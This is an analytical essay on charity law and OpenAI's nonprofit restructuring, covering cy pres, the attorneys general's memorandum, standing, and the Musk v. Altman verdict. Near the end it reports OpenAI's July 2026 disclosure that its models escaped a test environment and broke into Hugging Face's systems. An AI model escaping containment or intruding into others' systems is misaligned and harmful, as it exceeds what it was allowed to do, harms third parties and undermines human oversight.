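Two other groups attacked the December 2024 plan without asking for a cy pres case. The signers of Not For Private Gain's April letter included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that giving up control of AGI would threaten the nonprofit's charitable purpose and therefore be ultra vires under *Oberly*. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, keep the nonprofit in control and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. The letter does not mention cy pres, even in its footnotes, and the signers did not ask for a court hearing on a new purpose.

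This changes who would have to go to court and what they would have to prove. In a cy pres case, OpenAI would ask the court for permission and have to show that its purpose had failed. In an ultra vires case, an attorney general would normally sue and have to show that the plan endangered the purpose. The signers did not have to settle whether Delaware applies cy pres to a corporation's general assets. But under their argument, OpenAI had no duty to ask anyone before acting.

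Not For Private Gain also disputed OpenAI's promise of fair value. OpenAI had said that the exchange would multiply its donors' gifts many times over. The letter objected that the plan put no value on control, and that no price could make up for losing it. It argued that money could buy some influence over AGI, but in practice no longer as much as the nonprofit already had. The signers asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop the Milton Hershey School Trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. By their account, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate.

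That case does not bind judges in Delaware or California, and "no price" is a prediction about what money can achieve, not a rule of law. A charity may generally sell an asset and use the proceeds for the same purpose. If OpenAI had promised to spend every dollar on AI safety and on sharing AGI's benefits, the signers' argument would have been harder to make. The plan was so vulnerable because it combined losing control with spending the money on something else.

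The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners alleged that OpenAI had been breaching a charitable trust for years. They accepted that the nonprofit's transfer of its staff, research and computing resources to the for-profit in 2019 was technically acceptable, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. In their view, that control proved ineffective in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back under pressure from employees and investors. The December 2024 plan would remove even the formal control. They wanted California's attorney general to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charitable assets, valued at no less than $97.4 billion, to charities independent of OpenAI. That figure came from a bid for the nonprofit's assets by a group led by Elon Musk.

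Only the petitioners emphasized the 2020 amendment. They argued that money and technology from before April 2020 were still subject to the original clause, which included an undertaking to open source the technology, and that OpenAI had dropped this undertaking for private profit soon after its partnership with Microsoft began. *Queen of Angels* supports the argument that an amendment cannot release old assets from the original clause. But the amendment is a weak example of a change of purpose, because the original undertaking applied only "when applicable", which left the directors wide discretion, and the petitioners acknowledged good arguments against open-sourcing advanced AI.

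OpenAI sent its reply on 15 May 2025, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control, so its lawyers could answer many of the allegations by pointing out that the plan had changed. They wrote that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion" and compared the new structure to Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. On the charitable trust, they cited the fair value the nonprofit had received in 2019 and denied that anyone had diverted its assets to private use.

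This is a good answer to an allegation of theft, but a charity's assets can remain charitable and bring a fair price even if the charity stops doing what it exists to do. The lawyers distinguished three of the petitioners' cases, which involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities accused of handing property to their own members. They did not discuss *Queen of Angels*, where the charity lost even though it was to receive rent for its hospital.

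The lawyers also declined to argue about the scope of the California attorney general's authority or which state's law applied, because OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. They did not claim in this reply that the attorneys general's agreement could replace a court order. OpenAI only implied that by completing the recapitalization without seeking court approval.

### Can a purpose change while its words stay the same?

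The argument for court approval is much weaker against the October 2025 recapitalization. The nonprofit kept its purpose clause and the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Unlike the hospital corporation in *Queen of Angels*, it still carries on its main work, through a subsidiary. It will also make grants, including for health, but it no longer plans to give up its main work to do so. Not For Private Gain acknowledged part of this in a May 2025 follow-up letter, which noted "with appreciation" that OpenAI had abandoned any plan to change the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

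The five signers of the follow-up still thought the mission would lose much of its legal force. Under its operating agreement, the for-profit had to put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas a PBC's directors only have to balance the two. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favored profit, but their replacements would have the same duty to balance and might feel obliged to make the same choice. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its stated benefit, and the signers knew of no reported case in which any had. The attorneys general can supervise the nonprofit's board, but they have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit first.

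OpenAI had also recognized this difference. Asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, its president, Greg Brockman, said it needed to write its own rules, including a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain quoted his answer in its April letter.

OpenAI had published few details, so the follow-up assessed an ordinary PBC. The attorneys general later obtained better terms. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because the PBC's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. It still considered the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the letters, also questioned the value of the power over directors. He pointed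 out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the two boards were identical except for one person, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

The biggest remaining gap is over who benefits from AGI. The purpose is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which takes more than avoiding disasters. The PBC's directors must put the mission first on safety and security, but they can weigh shareholders' interests against it when deciding on prices, access or dividends. The nonprofit also lost the profit caps, which had given it its strongest claim on extreme wealth from AGI.

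A charity's purpose can change in substance while its wording stays the same, as in *Queen of Angels*, where the charity planned to stop running its hospital altogether. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, accepted weaker means of pursuing the same goal. To find a change of purpose, a court would have to decide that those means were so weak that the nonprofit could no longer seriously pursue the goal. A judge in either state would probably not decide that while the nonprofit can replace the PBC's board and stop the release of a dangerous model. The more promising claim is that the directors breached their duty by giving up too much for what they received, which is not a cy pres question.

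If a judge did find a change of purpose, the new arrangement would easily pass the "as near as possible" part of the test because it is so close to the old one. But the judge would first have to find that the original purpose had failed, and OpenAI has always maintained that it is still pursuing that purpose.

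## Was the attorneys general's non-objection enough, and could anyone else sue?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the October 2025 recapitalization and bargained over its terms before agreeing not to object, but no judge considered whether it changed the nonprofit's purpose.

### What the two offices agreed to

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted to keep the nonprofit in control, put its safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, and ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly in money and access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement included none of Moelis's figures. She issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025. The day before, the office of California's attorney general, Rob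 Bonta, had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI containing much the same commitments.

In the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI confirmed that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". The words "as of the Recapitalization" mean only that the deal itself would not change the purpose clause, so OpenAI did not promise never to amend it. The memorandum also doesn't require the nonprofit to notify the attorney general before amending its own certificate.

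The PBC's mission has more protection. The PBC cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving. This indirectly protects the nonprofit's clause, because the memorandum requires the two missions to be identical and a board that rewrote the clause would have to change the PBC's mission too.

Control of the PBC works in a similar way. The nonprofit can appoint and remove directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and its board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, which also requires 21 days' notice. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete. But the board does not need the attorney general's consent, so if OpenAI revived something like the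 December 2024 plan, an attorney general who could not talk the board out of it would have to go to court.

### What non-objection means in law

Bonta's office promised that it "shall not object to the Recapitalization". It relied on information from OpenAI, including a representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, its business did not change materially, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. In the memorandum's last paragraph, the office "reserves all rights and waives none". It is more sensible to read this as preserving the attorney general's right to sue over anything other than the transaction OpenAI described, including the directors' later conduct, because a literal reading would cancel the promise.

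A judgment in a cy pres case, by contrast, would bind both the charity and the attorney general. The memorandum doesn't mention cy pres, and it contains no finding that the purpose had failed or that nonprofit control was only a means of pursuing it. If the law required a court's approval, the attorneys general could not supply it by declining to object, though they could remove the most likely plaintiffs.

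Two further clauses limit the memorandum's effect. Under the first, its terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI and do not determine their rights in other litigation. OpenAI therefore could not treat the memorandum as a ruling in its favor in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which was already under way. Under the second, disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. That court could decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises, but such a case would not be an application to change the charity's purpose.

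California precedent also suggests that an attorney general's inaction does not stop other people from suing. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court let three trustees sue even though the attorney general had declined to act. A Delaware judge might give Jennings's statement more weight, because the court in *Oberly* remarked that an attorney general who leaves a transaction unchallenged effectively ratifies it. That would help OpenAI most against a complaint about price or conflicts of interest. It would help less against a claim that the directors acted ultra vires, since Delaware courts have traditionally treated such acts as void, and a void act cannot ordinarily be ratified.

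It is less clear whether the agreement binds later attorneys general. Bonta's office signed it "on behalf of the People of the State of California", one clause refers to the attorney general's discretion as "his/her sole discretion", and neither side can end the agreement alone. These details suggest that the office made the commitment and that it would outlast Bonta. A successor would probably have to honor the promise about the October 2025 transaction, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate. But courts are often reluctant to let an official sign away a successor's duty to protect the public, and the memorandum does not address the point directly. A successor could in any case act on later breaches. Jennings has made a similar threat. Not For Private Gain quotes her remark in the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

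### Why settle a case you could bring?

By the time the attorneys general had to decide, OpenAI had dropped the plan that was easiest to challenge. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings would have had to persuade a Delaware judge, on unsettled law, that a charity had abandoned its purpose even though it had kept its purpose clause and the power to replace the public benefit corporation's board. If she had lost, OpenAI could have restructured on its own terms.

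By settling, the two offices also obtained terms that a judge would have had little basis to order. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. It must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI had good reason to accept these terms because part of its funding depended on restructuring by the end of 2025.

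Some of the other terms have little to do with charity law. The memorandum states that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for California's economy, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in the state. A judge applying cy pres would have no reason to consider either. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court rejected the idea that a charity may change course whenever the result would not harm the public interest. These terms don't prove that Bonta traded the charity's interests for jobs, and the headquarters promise doesn't apply if it would hinder the nonprofit's mission. But officials can consider such benefits in a settlement without explaining how much they mattered, whereas a judge would have had to give reasons, and the losing side could have appealed.

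### Who else could have gone to court?

Most of the restructuring's opponents had no right to sue, so they wrote letters and petitions to the attorneys general. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, an interview recorded in March 2025, Rose Chan Loui listed who can sue over a breach of charitable trust under California's Corporations Code: the charity or one of its members, an officer, a director, a person with a "reversionary contractual or property interest" in the assets, and the attorney general.

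The charity and its directors were unlikely to sue over a transaction the board had approved. A dissenting director could have sued, as the three trustees did in *Holt*, but a former director like Musk does not have a director's standing to sue.

Donors usually give up any say over a gift unless its terms reserve one. If a donor gives the tuberculosis clinic $1 million under a written agreement that the money comes back if the clinic closes, she has a reversionary interest and can sue to protect it. Another donor might give the same amount after the clinic's director assures him by email that it will never close. He would have to persuade a court that the emails amount to a contract. Musk was in roughly the second donor's position. Chan Loui noted that he had "something in writing" but no typical grant agreement, and nothing that entitled him to his money back.

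The attorney general can also let a private party sue in the state's name, as a relator. A relator enforces the public's rights, so Musk could have sued as one without a special interest of his own. California's attorney general refused him relator status in April 2025.

Chan Loui also raised the possibility that a court might appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public if the attorneys general stayed silent. This became much less likely once both offices had negotiated over the transaction. Even a judge who thought they had got a poor deal could hardly find that nobody had represented the public.

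### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He alleged, among other things, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his gifts to OpenAI, which came to about $38 million. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. To get such an order, Musk had to show that he was likely to win, and she considered it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a trust. But she wrote that if they had, and the trust was breached, the balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had pledged not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She offered an early trial of the claim.

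Chan Loui found the judge's analysis confusing because it made the existence of a trust depend on what Musk and the founders had agreed. She argued that the nonprofit's assets were charitable whatever Musk expected, since OpenAI had committed them to the public, and that his emails affected only whether he was the right person to bring the case. If she is right, a ruling that Musk's gifts created no trust would have ended his claim but not the public's.

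The trial began in late April 2026 before a nine-member advisory jury, which gives its opinion on claims that the judge must decide. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The judge had twice refused before trial to end the case on the ground that Musk sued too late, because the facts were disputed.

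On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether OpenAI had changed its purpose. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt had a point, because the jury rejected Musk's account of the timing after hearing him testify. But the verdict doesn't show that there was no breach, since a plaintiff can sue too late over a real one. It is even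 less informative about the October 2025 recapitalization, which OpenAI completed more than a year after Musk sued.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The jury's verdict was advisory, and Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a reviewing court. The appeal would therefore have to focus on the judge's own decision.

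The status of that appeal is unclear, as is the date of any final judgment, which a party normally needs before appealing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, mentions Musk's defeat but not an appeal. It is mainly about an antitrust case that two of Musk's companies have brought against OpenAI in Texas, which has no bearing on the charitable trust claim.

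An appeal might not settle much about charity law. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the court will keep to a narrow question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. The article also says the case suggests how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk could afford a three-week trial, which few donors can, but he also owned a competing AI company, which made him an awkward representative of the public interest.

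### Have the conditions protected the purpose?

With Musk's claims dismissed, the main protection for the nonprofit's purpose is the conditions the attorneys general negotiated. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain thought these conditions might lead to more active supervision, because the attorneys general could now enforce specific promises as well as the directors' general duties. However, the document defining the Safety and Security Committee's powers was not public, so outsiders could not tell how far those powers extended.

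Not For Private Gain (2026) published a second assessment of each commitment in September. OpenAI did well on the formal ones. The mission was unchanged, and the nonprofit still held its Class N shares. The safety committee had also used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's trial that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

The signers were more worried about how the nonprofit was supervising the PBC. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signers thought the hack was foreseeable and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that PBC directors may consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. They also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit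 had no chief executive. OpenAI had until late October to seat a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not yet named one.

The signers had campaigned against the restructuring and had only public information to work from. They did not know whether the safety committee had played any part in the decisions before the hack. Even a serious security failure does not show that directors put profit first.

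Board chair Bret Taylor's testimony in Musk's trial bears more directly on the charitable purpose. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". One answer about staffing is weak evidence of how the board sees the nonprofit's role. But OpenAI's best argument that the charitable purpose survived is that the nonprofit still pursues it by controlling the PBC. If the directors came to see the nonprofit as only a grantmaker, it would in practice resemble the charity OpenAI proposed in December 2024.

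The signers can publicize a breach of the conditions, but they are not parties to the memorandum and probably could not enforce it. The PBC reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale required a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, the nonprofit would have to notify the California attorney general, who would have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.
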